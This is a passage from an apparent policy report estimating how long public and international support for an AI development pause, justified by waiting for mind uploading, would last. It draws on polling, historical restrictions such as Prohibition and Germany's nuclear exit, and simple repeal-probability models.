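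### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the effect of naming uploading with a framing experiment. They would randomly assign a representative sample to four groups:

| | No upload argument | Upload argument |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety argument** | Neither | Upload only |
| **Safety argument** | Safety only | Both |

All four groups should read about the same policy, including its length and price. For example, the pause might last 30 years, delay some new medicines and cost the average household $500 a year. The researchers would have to choose these figures. Without them, people who read about uploading might guess that the pause would last longer, and their answers would mix a dislike of uploading with a dislike of waiting.

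Respondents would then choose between the pause, mandatory guardrails and no new rules. Leaving out the guardrails option would inflate support for a pause, as the AI Policy Institute's survey shows. The researchers could also offer to send a message to each respondent's representative, because agreeing with a policy takes less effort than acting on it.

The difference between "both" and "safety only" would give the net effect of adding uploading, which the formula calculates. Comparing "upload only" with "neither" would show whether uploading persuades anyone by itself. If uploading helped in the second comparison but hurt in the first, the two arguments would be weakening each other.

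The experiment would have to be large. If the true effect was a loss of 3.6 points, as in the example above, the researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Interviewing all four groups, or 12,000 people, would cost $60,000 at an assumed $5 each. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split into four groups, could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more.

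Using a cheaper sample from Prolific would be a mistake. Pauketat and colleagues found in a 2024 comparison that Prolific respondents differed significantly from the more representative sample on 82% of the questions. They warn that a message might seem persuasive on Prolific but work less well on the general public, and adjusting for religion and politics might not correct this.

Comparing four separate groups would show only the net change. A loss of 3.6 points could mean that a few people left and nobody joined, or that many left and almost as many joined. To estimate *g* and *l* separately, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they read the argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this design. Participants completed a survey about AI, read a randomly assigned packet, and then answered again. The "Doomsday" packet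 contained articles about severe risks from AI.

People who have just given an answer may stick to it to seem consistent, so the researchers should ask the first set of questions a week or two earlier. They could add a fifth group to test the effect of secrecy. Its members would read the safety argument, say whether they supported the pause, and then see a news report revealing that the campaign's leaders had planned for uploading all along. The researchers would ask them again about the pause, and whether they still believed what the campaign had told them about the danger of AI.

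## How long publics accept costly restrictions

A good argument might win enough support to pass an AI pause, but a pause long enough to develop uploading would have to keep that support for decades. People have tired of some costly rules within months and turned against others during a crisis. A few rules have outlasted their majority support because they were hard to repeal. An AI pause with a 5% chance of repeal each year would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

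### Why support fades and some laws survive

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". A shocking event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. Then they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many get discouraged or bored, and public attention moves to another issue. Downs added that agencies set up during the enthusiastic phase often keep working after the public has lost interest.

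A successful AI pause could speed up this cycle. The Hugging Face incident horrified people in Engagious's focus groups, but a pause that worked would prevent similar incidents. Voters would hear less about the danger each year, while companies and investors who had lost money would still have reason to lobby for repeal.

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat because people's demand for further action falls when a government does more about an issue. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. Under Wlezien's model, that share should fall after Congress passes a strict law, such as a pause, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. People might be satisfied with the law rather than want it repealed, but a politician defending the pause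 could no longer count on the public demand that had produced it.

Changes of government also threaten restrictions, because new leaders have less reason to defend their predecessors' policies. But people get used to rules, officials build careers on enforcing them, and some businesses profit from them. Moral stigma can also protect a ban, as it has with human cloning, though hardly anyone has to give up anything because of that ban.

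### Following the rules during COVID-19

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) combines 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile phone data on people's movements in 124 countries. The data cover March to December 2020, before mass vaccination. The analysis adjusts for the strictness of each government's rules, so that behaviour allowed under relaxed rules is not counted as disobedience.

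Respondents initially rated their physical distancing at an average of 4.24 on a five-point scale. Five to six months after the first compulsory measures, avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points and avoidance of going out by 0.54. Later in the year, both recovered slightly. Mask wearing rose throughout and was 0.99 points above its starting level after seven to eight months.

People therefore didn't tire of every rule. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, but staying away from friends and family gets harder the longer it lasts. Even adherence to distancing fell by only about 15% at its lowest point, so many people must have kept following the rules fairly closely.

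The cause of the decline is less clear. Adherence fell further in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people had simply run out of money. Changes in the death rate didn't fully explain the decline either. Petherick and colleagues consider psychological fatigue plausible but had no direct measure of it. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports an experiment with 1,584 people in which fatigue reduced their intention to follow health advice, which gives this explanation some support.

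Adherence fell more slowly in countries where people generally trust one another, but trust in institutions made little difference. This could be a problem for an AI pause, since many people would suspect rival companies and countries of cheating.

Support for a rule can also change separately from obedience to it. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic, while adherence was mostly stable. The danger from an unbuilt AI would be much harder for the public to see than each new wave of the pandemic, which appeared in the hospital figures.

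An AI pause would require very little of most citizens, because the rules would apply to companies and researchers. In that respect it would be more like wearing a mask than staying at home. The pandemic results therefore probably exaggerate how quickly most citizens would tire of a pause. However, those results cover less than two years, and a pause might last thirty.

### Germany's nuclear exit

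German governments changed their policy on nuclear power several times, as El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear* (2026) recounts. Gerhard Schröder's centre-left coalition adopted the first exit plan in 2002. Angela Merkel's conservative-liberal coalition let the reactors run longer in 2010. Merkel reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Eight reactors closed that year, and the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022.

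*Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (Business Standard, 2023) reports that 54% of Germans supported Merkel's response to the Fukushima disaster in a June 2011 poll for the broadcaster ARD. In an April 2023 ARD poll, only a third thought it right to close the last three reactors. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and energy prices had soared. The government kept the reactors running for an extra three and a half months, then closed them anyway.

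*Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* (Kyllmann, 2023) reports a YouGov poll from the same month that offered more choices. In that poll, 26% wanted a complete exit at that point, 32% wanted to run the reactors for a limited time, and 33% wanted to run them indefinitely. Most respondents seem to have accepted that nuclear power would end, but many disliked the date. This reading is tentative because the exact wording of the question was not available.

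Three years later, Germans were still divided over the nuclear exit. In March 2026, 53% called it wrong and 40% called it right, according to SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026). That month Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed that it had been a strategic mistake but said it was "irreversible".

The obstacles are partly political. Merz would need a majority in the Bundestag to return to nuclear power, according to *Merz*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR. His Social Democratic coalition partners oppose a return, and he refuses to work with the far-right AfD, whose votes he would need instead. Some engineers dispute that the exit is physically irreversible. In June 2026, former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*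 (2026).

Germany's government completed an unpopular policy, and a later chancellor who regretted it did not try to reverse it. Supporters of a pause could find this encouraging, but a pause would be easier to reverse. Restarting a partly dismantled reactor would take years and a lot of money, whereas a government that left MIRI's draft agreement could almost immediately resume using the AI chips kept in monitored facilities.

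Germans also had alternatives they liked. In the SINUS-Institut survey, 62% wanted solar power in the future electricity supply and 60% wanted wind, compared with 39% for nuclear power. By 2022 nuclear power supplied only 6.4% of German electricity, so the last step of the exit was small. An AI pause would be easier to bear if people could keep using existing models, as MIRI proposes, but those models might not adequately replace what later models could do.

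### Switzerland's temporary ban on GM crops

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently in June 2025. It will now last until at least the end of 2030, 25 years after the vote. The reasons for keeping it have changed along the way:

| New end date | Main reason for the extension |
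|---|---|
| November 2013 | To finish a national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants |
| End of 2017 | To settle the rules as part of wider farm policy |
| End of 2021 | To work out how to protect GM-free farming and where GM crops could grow |
| End of 2025 | To consider rules for newer methods such as gene editing |
| End of 2030 | To avoid a legal gap while the government drafts a law on those methods |

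The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* first justifies the moratorium on GM plants by arguing that scientists needed time to finish their research. In 2012 they reported no evidence that GM plants harmed health or the environment, but Parliament kept the moratorium. This shows that a pause justified by the need for research can continue after the research is finished. Supporters of an AI pause might welcome this, but opponents could cite it as evidence that a temporary restriction will become permanent whatever scientists find.

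Parliament's lower house approved the last two extensions by 144 votes to 27 and by 153 to 42, and nobody in the upper house voted against the latest one. These votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks, since politicians may see no benefit in reopening the argument.

The moratorium has also given some groups a stake in keeping it. According to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*, the senator Peter Hegglin argued that marketing Swiss food as GM-free was working. VLOG, a trade association for GM-free food, welcomed an earlier extension in *Switzerland extends moratorium* as good news for the whole European sector. But another senator, Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger, called the policy a "complete innovation blockade".

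Most Swiss people give up very little under the country's GM moratorium. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains that the moratorium doesn't cover field trials or the sale of GM food and animal feed. The AI equivalent would be a country that stopped training powerful models but kept importing them from America. A worldwide pause would not allow that, so the Swiss moratorium's long life is little evidence of how long people would accept a halt that took away something they wanted.

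### American Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks in the United States, took effect in January 1920. Repealing it required the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator who had helped write the amendment, said repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The amendment was repealed in December 1933, nearly fourteen years after the ban began.

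The best-known opinion figures on Prohibition come from the *Literary Digest*, a magazine that mailed out millions of ballots. In 1922, 39% of those who replied wanted to enforce the law, 41% wanted to relax it and 21% wanted repeal. By 1930 the share for repeal had reached 40%. In 1932 the magazine offered only two choices, and 73% chose repeal. Its samples were unrepresentative, and it wrongly predicted the result of the 1936 presidential election. But when states elected delegates to vote on repeal in 1933, supporters of repeal also got about 73% of the vote.

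Prohibition had visibly failed. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking at first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of it. Gangsters grew rich by supplying alcohol. The Great Depression then made the tax revenue and jobs from legal alcohol much more attractive.

Opponents of Prohibition were also well organised. Rich industrialists paid for a campaign against the amendment, and in 1929 Pauline Sabin founded a women's organisation for repeal. Sabin argued that the law was harming families, which its supporters had long claimed to protect. Opponents of an AI pause could similarly argue that it was harming sick children by delaying new medicines.

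An AI pause would be easier to enforce than Prohibition in one respect, because anyone can ferment fruit but few people can assemble thousands of advanced chips. However, it would also be easier to repeal, because Congress could undo the Sanders–Casar bill with an ordinary law rather than a constitutional amendment.

### What people will pay, and who else has to pay

Climate agreements provide a closer test of how price affects support, because they impose costs now to prevent damage later. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged hypothetical agreements that differed in features including the cost to an average household, how many countries took part and what happened to countries that broke the rules. These features varied randomly and independently,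 so the study could estimate the effect of each one.

Support fell as the household cost rose, and it grew when more countries joined. People in all four countries responded similarly, although some were more supportive to begin with. Making an agreement look fairer and more effective raised American support from 29% to 47%, still short of a majority. A later study by Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout, described by ECONtribute, also found that people were more willing to bear climate costs if other countries contributed.

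The pause polls did not mention a cost to households. These climate results suggest that mentioning one would reduce support, and that a country leaving the agreement would reduce it further. However, Bechtel and Scheve's respondents only imagined paying, and nobody followed them for years to see whether they came to resent the cost more or stopped noticing it.

### Attitudes to AI are still changing quickly

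In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, 55% said so. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports its surveys with Bentley University, covers a longer period. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup let people say that AI did equal harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026, which probably explains why its figures are lower than Quinnipiac's.

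In Gallup's results, Americans' opinion of AI improved by nine points and then worsened by eight over three years. A pause that became law when opinion of AI was low could lose support if opinion improved again.

Young adults' views of AI have changed most. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. If they keep that view as they age, it could help sustain a long pause, because they will be voters for decades. But their views shifted 20 points in two years, so they could easily shift back.

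### How likely is a pause to last?

Suppose a pause has the same chance *h* of repeal every year. Its chance of lasting *t* years is then:

(1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If a restriction has a 5% chance of repeal each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. To have at least an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of repeal must be 3.4% or less.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years |
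|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 36% |
| 3.4% | 71% | 50% | 35% | 18% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |

If a pause had a 3.4% chance of being repealed each year, or about 13% in each four-year American presidential term, it would have even odds of lasting five terms, or twenty years. A pause would have to be quite secure to have odds that good, since Germany's first plan to exit nuclear power didn't survive its first change of chancellor intact and Prohibition lasted less than 14 years.

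A pause is less likely to last if it depends on more than one country. If the United States and China each had an independent 5% chance of leaving each year, and either departure ended the pause, it would have a 13% chance of lasting 20 years. The two chances probably aren't independent, but one country's departure would still put pressure on the other to leave.

Waiting for emulated humans could take far more than 20 years. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey expected the first one in about 2125. A pause would have an even chance of lasting that long if the chance of repeal were about 0.7% each year. If the chance of repeal were 5% each year, the pause would have roughly a 1 in 160 chance of lasting until then.

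The formula underestimates a pause's chance of lasting if nobody knows how secure the pause is. If the yearly chance of repeal is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is 5%, but the chance of lasting 20 years is 48%, compared with 36% if the yearly chance were known to be 5%. The chance is higher because a pause with a 1% yearly risk would usually survive. If the pause did last 20 years, observers could also be fairly confident that its yearly risk was 1%.

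The formula is too optimistic in that it counts only repeal. A government could keep the law but stop enforcing it, or add so many exemptions that developers could do nearly everything they did before.

### Would a distant goal help?

A long wait could reduce support. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which a lockdown's length reduced acceptance more than its scope did. A lockdown is much more unpleasant than an AI pause, but telling voters that they were waiting for emulated humans would probably make them expect a longer pause. If the wait lasted until 2125, almost no one voting in 2026 would live to see it end.

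Advocates could set interim goals, such as emulating a mouse, to show that the pause was producing results, but this would help only if researchers met them. After two or three missed deadlines, the public might reasonably conclude that the project was failing, and the pause would lose its stated purpose even if AI was as dangerous as ever. Swiss politicians avoided this problem because they could replace one reason for their moratorium with another.

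An uploading programme might also create its own supporters, as the Swiss moratorium did. Scientists and equipment companies would depend on its funding, and relatives of volunteers whose brains were in storage would want the programme finished. These groups would defend the programme, but not necessarily the pause. Brain mappers already rely on AI to trace neurons, so they might lobby for better AI to speed up their work.

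### Forgone cures and income

The main costs of a pause could be almost as invisible as its benefits. If AI would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, average income after a 20-year pause would be about 18% lower than it could have been. But people usually compare their income with last year's or their neighbour's, so they might not notice even a loss this large.

Voters would be more likely to notice what they were giving up if another country left the pause and grew faster, or if AI companies publicised what they could have built. A crisis could also make the loss obvious, as the jump in energy prices did in Germany. During a war or a new pandemic, voters might want their government to build the most powerful AI it could.

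Medicine is probably where a pause would be hardest to defend. Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but Quinnipiac University found them almost evenly split on health care, at 45% to 43%. In FLI's survey, a large majority called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. A patient group could introduce a dying child and ask why the government had forbidden anyone to try to find a cure with AI, without having to prove that AI would have found one.

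A government under that pressure might allow one exception, perhaps a large training run for drug discovery. Germany kept three reactors running for a few extra months and then closed them. If the training run produced a much more capable AI model, the government could order the developers to delete it, but they would still know how to build another.

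## Differences between countries

Even if one government refused every such exception, the pause could still end because another government left it. Americans are among the people most worried about AI, while people in China and India seem less worried, and none of the uploading studies described so far was designed to sample either country. The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI accidents, but neither has offered to stop developing AI. If a pause needed three countries and each had a 2% chance of leaving every year, it would have about a 30% chance of lasting 20 years.

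### Who is worried about AI

Pew Research Center asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, give results for 25 countries, including these six:

| Country | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Have heard a lot about AI |
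|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

The share of Americans who were "more concerned" had risen slightly to 52% by June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans were also the most likely of 32 nationalities to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

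People in richer countries generally worry more about AI, especially about its effect on work. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% of people in high-income countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in middle-income countries, where more people were unsure.

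A country can rank very differently depending on the question asked. South Koreans were the least likely of the 25 publics to be mainly concerned about AI in 2025. Yet Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) lists South Korea among the countries most pessimistic about jobs, where around seven in ten or more people expect losses. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, whereas Pew found few people anywhere who were mainly excited. Pew offered a "both equally" option, which may explain some of that difference.

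These Pew surveys did not include China or any Gulf state. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About three in five people in emerging economies, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. The United States therefore probably has both one of the publics most open to a pause and the companies with the most to lose from one.

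A few polls outside the United States have asked about a halt itself. In January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI in a YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. In 2023, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing asked 566 people about the open letter that called for a six-month pause. Just over a quarter supported pausing work on models more powerful than GPT-4, while about nine in ten wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model. The Chinese sample was small and unrepresentative, but its respondents' preference for rules over a halt resembles what the AI Policy Institute found among American voters.

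### Why AI has not divided voters

Party leaders are more likely to take up a pause if it wins them votes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on AI and automation, run in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

Respondents read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement at all. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on the website Change.org. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign something. The statements changed those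 shares as follows:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The study's conclusion that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation is too broad. The pessimistic statement, the one most like a pause campaign's message, made people neither more nor less willing to sign, even though it made more of them want the government to act.

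The statements mostly moved people who initially disagreed with them, so opinion shifted towards the middle. Only about 3% of the sample later signed a petition on the website, and 52% of them chose the balanced one. A party would gain little from using this issue to separate its voters from its rivals' voters. The pattern was similar in all three countries, despite their very different political systems. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they could no longer detect any effect on policy preferences.

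The experiment is limited evidence of how people would respond to a proposed pause. Its statements were about jobs and the economy, not extinction, and none of its nine policies would have halted AI development. An invented politician also can't trigger party loyalties as Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders could. By September 2026, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so the United States may already have begun to polarise on the issue.

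### Uploading outside the West

The studies of mind uploading cover few countries, and their respondents were mostly Americans, Finns, Britons and members of online panels. Religion seemed to relate differently to opinions about uploading in the United States and Finland, so predicting opinion in China, Japan or India from these samples would be little better than guessing.

Research on related subjects suggests that opinion on mind uploading may differ between countries in surprising ways. In a Pew survey of 20 places published in 2020, a median of 14% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, but 64% of Indians did. An Indian government might therefore find enhancement much easier to defend than a German one.

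When Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared 467 people from seven countries in 2007, the Americans were the least negative about robots. The Japanese participants were not particularly positive, although Western writers often suppose that Japanese people are unusually comfortable with humanlike machines. Japan has only about one deceased organ donor a year per million people, compared with nearly 50 in the United States. Hospital practice explains some of this difference, but many Japanese people have also been reluctant to regard a brain-dead patient as dead, and they could be similarly reluctant to accept destructive scanning.

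Many Chinese people have already seen uploading presented as a political choice. In *The Wandering Earth 2*, a 2023 film that earned about $600 million, governments ban a project to upload people and decide to move the planet instead. Some supporters of uploading turn to terrorism. Chinese respondents' answers to a poll about uploading would partly reflect what they thought of the film.

### Language, samples and censorship

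The usual Chinese term for mind uploading, *yishi shangchuan*, literally means "consciousness uploading". It implies that the consciousness moves to the computer, and the copy objection is that it does not. A fair comparison would need a neutral description of the procedure and a second translator to check that the meaning had survived translation.

People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Psychologists have found that Japanese and Chinese respondents choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do. This could have raised the "both equally" figures for Japan and South Korea, although Germany's is nearly as high as Japan's.

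Differences in sampling can matter even more. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in emerging economies rate their own AI training and literacy higher than people in advanced economies do. Yet in Pew's in-person interviews, only 14% of Indians said they had heard a lot about AI. The most likely explanation is that Gillespie and colleagues recruited through online panels, which miss people who are rarely online.

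Polls in the Gulf have a different sampling problem. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 residents of the United Arab Emirates online in a poll for Google. Nearly nine in ten of the country's residents are foreigners, so a representative sample would consist mostly of people who have no say in government policy.

In China, foreign pollsters need a licensed local partner and official approval, and respondents may not answer candidly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments. They showed one group several harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Communist Party, and asked each person only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing their own view. More than 90% of respondents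 said they supported the party when asked directly, but support was roughly 50–70% in the list experiments.

The Chinese government has made AI a national priority, so anyone in China who endorsed a pause would be criticising official policy, although AI is a less dangerous subject than the Communist Party. A list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements they agree with, would be a better way to measure support for a pause than a direct question.

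### What Washington, Beijing and Brussels have agreed to

The main result of Trump and Xi's September summit was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

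On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

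AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the most concrete new commitment, that neither country should launch a major military operation without involving a human. Emulated humans would make this commitment ambiguous. If the law counted an emulation as human, a general could hand a decision to a copy that thought a thousand times faster than he did and still claim to have kept the commitment.

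None of these agreements is a step towards a halt, and Trump has presented the talks as compatible with a race. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). Stopping now would also preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials would have reason to resist a halt.

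The European Union regulates AI without halting it. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must assess and reduce the model's risks. MIRI's draft would ban a training run a tenth of that size. The Act defines AI broadly enough that an emulated human might count, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A European laboratory could therefore probably test an emulation, but it would have to follow the Act's rules once it put the emulation to work.

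### Three brain projects with other aims

The European Union, the United States and China have all funded large brain research programmes, but none has made uploading an official goal. Europe came closest with the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 after its founder, Henry Markram, had promised to simulate a human brain within a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that the project was too narrow and badly run. Its organisers changed the leadership and refocused it on shared tools and data, and it ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million.

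The American BRAIN Initiative, launched in 2013, develops ways to record and map brains, mainly to help treat brain disorders. Its annual budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. A government that wanted to shorten an AI pause through neuroscience would have to reverse that decline.

China's Brain Project started in 2021. Its planners describe it as basic research on how the brain works, with two branches, one for treating brain disease and one for developing brain-inspired AI. The AI branch is almost the opposite of the upload proposal, because it uses neuroscience to build better AI. To join a pause for the sake of uploading, China would have to give up much of that AI work and move the same scientists to a project that an American nonprofit suggested.

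### Three countries for twenty years

Suppose a pause needs *n* countries, each has a yearly chance *h* of leaving, and they decide independently. The formula for one country then becomes:

(1 − *h*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

If each of three countries has a 2% chance of leaving the pause each year, the probability that none leaves in a given year is 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 0.94. The probability that all three stay for 20 years is 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or 0.30.

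| Necessary countries | 1% yearly chance of leaving | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 2 | 67% | 45% | 13% |
| 3 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |

The pause would have a 50% chance of lasting 20 years if each of the three countries had only about a 1.1% chance of leaving each year.

Past arms control treaties make 2% look plausible. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after 31. Each treaty had two main parties, so there were two departures in about 120 country-years, or 1.6% a year. Two treaties are far too few for a reliable estimate, and these two are well known partly because they collapsed.

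The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a much better record, with about 190 members and only one announced withdrawal, by North Korea, since it took effect in 1970. But most members had no nuclear weapons to give up, and the treaty let five countries keep theirs, whereas an AI pause would demand the most from the countries furthest ahead. A country can also cheat without leaving a treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons.

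The formula's least realistic assumption is that countries leave independently of each other. A war or a recession could make several governments leave at once, which hurts the overall odds less than separate departures would. If half of each country's 2% annual chance of leaving came from shocks that made all three leave together, the chance of the pause lasting 20 years would rise from 30% to about 45%.

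The countries would also have to agree on uploading before the halt began. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three governments has a 60% chance of accepting a halt, and that a government that accepts it has a 50% chance of also accepting uploading as its purpose. If they decide independently, there is a 22% chance that all three accept the halt, but just under a 3% chance that they all accept both the halt and its purpose. Real governments bargain with one another, so their decisions would not be independent. Still, every country whose consent is necessary could reject either the halt or its purpose.

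### Whether a few states could decide for the rest

A supporter of the pause could reply that it needs the agreement of very few countries. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If the United States, China and these suppliers agreed to stop, other countries would find it extremely hard to train a powerful model. Trump has also said he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, which would give inspectors fewer countries to visit.

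This is a good argument that a pause could be enforced, but not that the rest of the world would consent to it. The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 12 mostly middle-income countries, where a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% the European Union. In half of the countries, people trusted their own government more than any of the three. People in poorer countries could reasonably resent losing the economic growth that AI might have brought them if the United States and China paused it out of fear of each other.

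The reply is even weaker for uploading. A halt stops both rivals, but an emulation programme would give whoever ran it thousands of fast, loyal researchers. China could accept a ban on training AI and still regard an American computer running emulated engineers as cheating, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. Each side would want to know whose citizens the volunteers were, where the computers were and who held the emulation files.

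Rival countries could build one uploading laboratory together, as they have done with nuclear fusion. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build the ITER reactor in France, and they have kept working on it through wars and sanctions. They planned to switch it on in 2016 and now expect research to begin in 2034. If a joint uploading project were delayed as long, the AI pause would have to last another 18 years.
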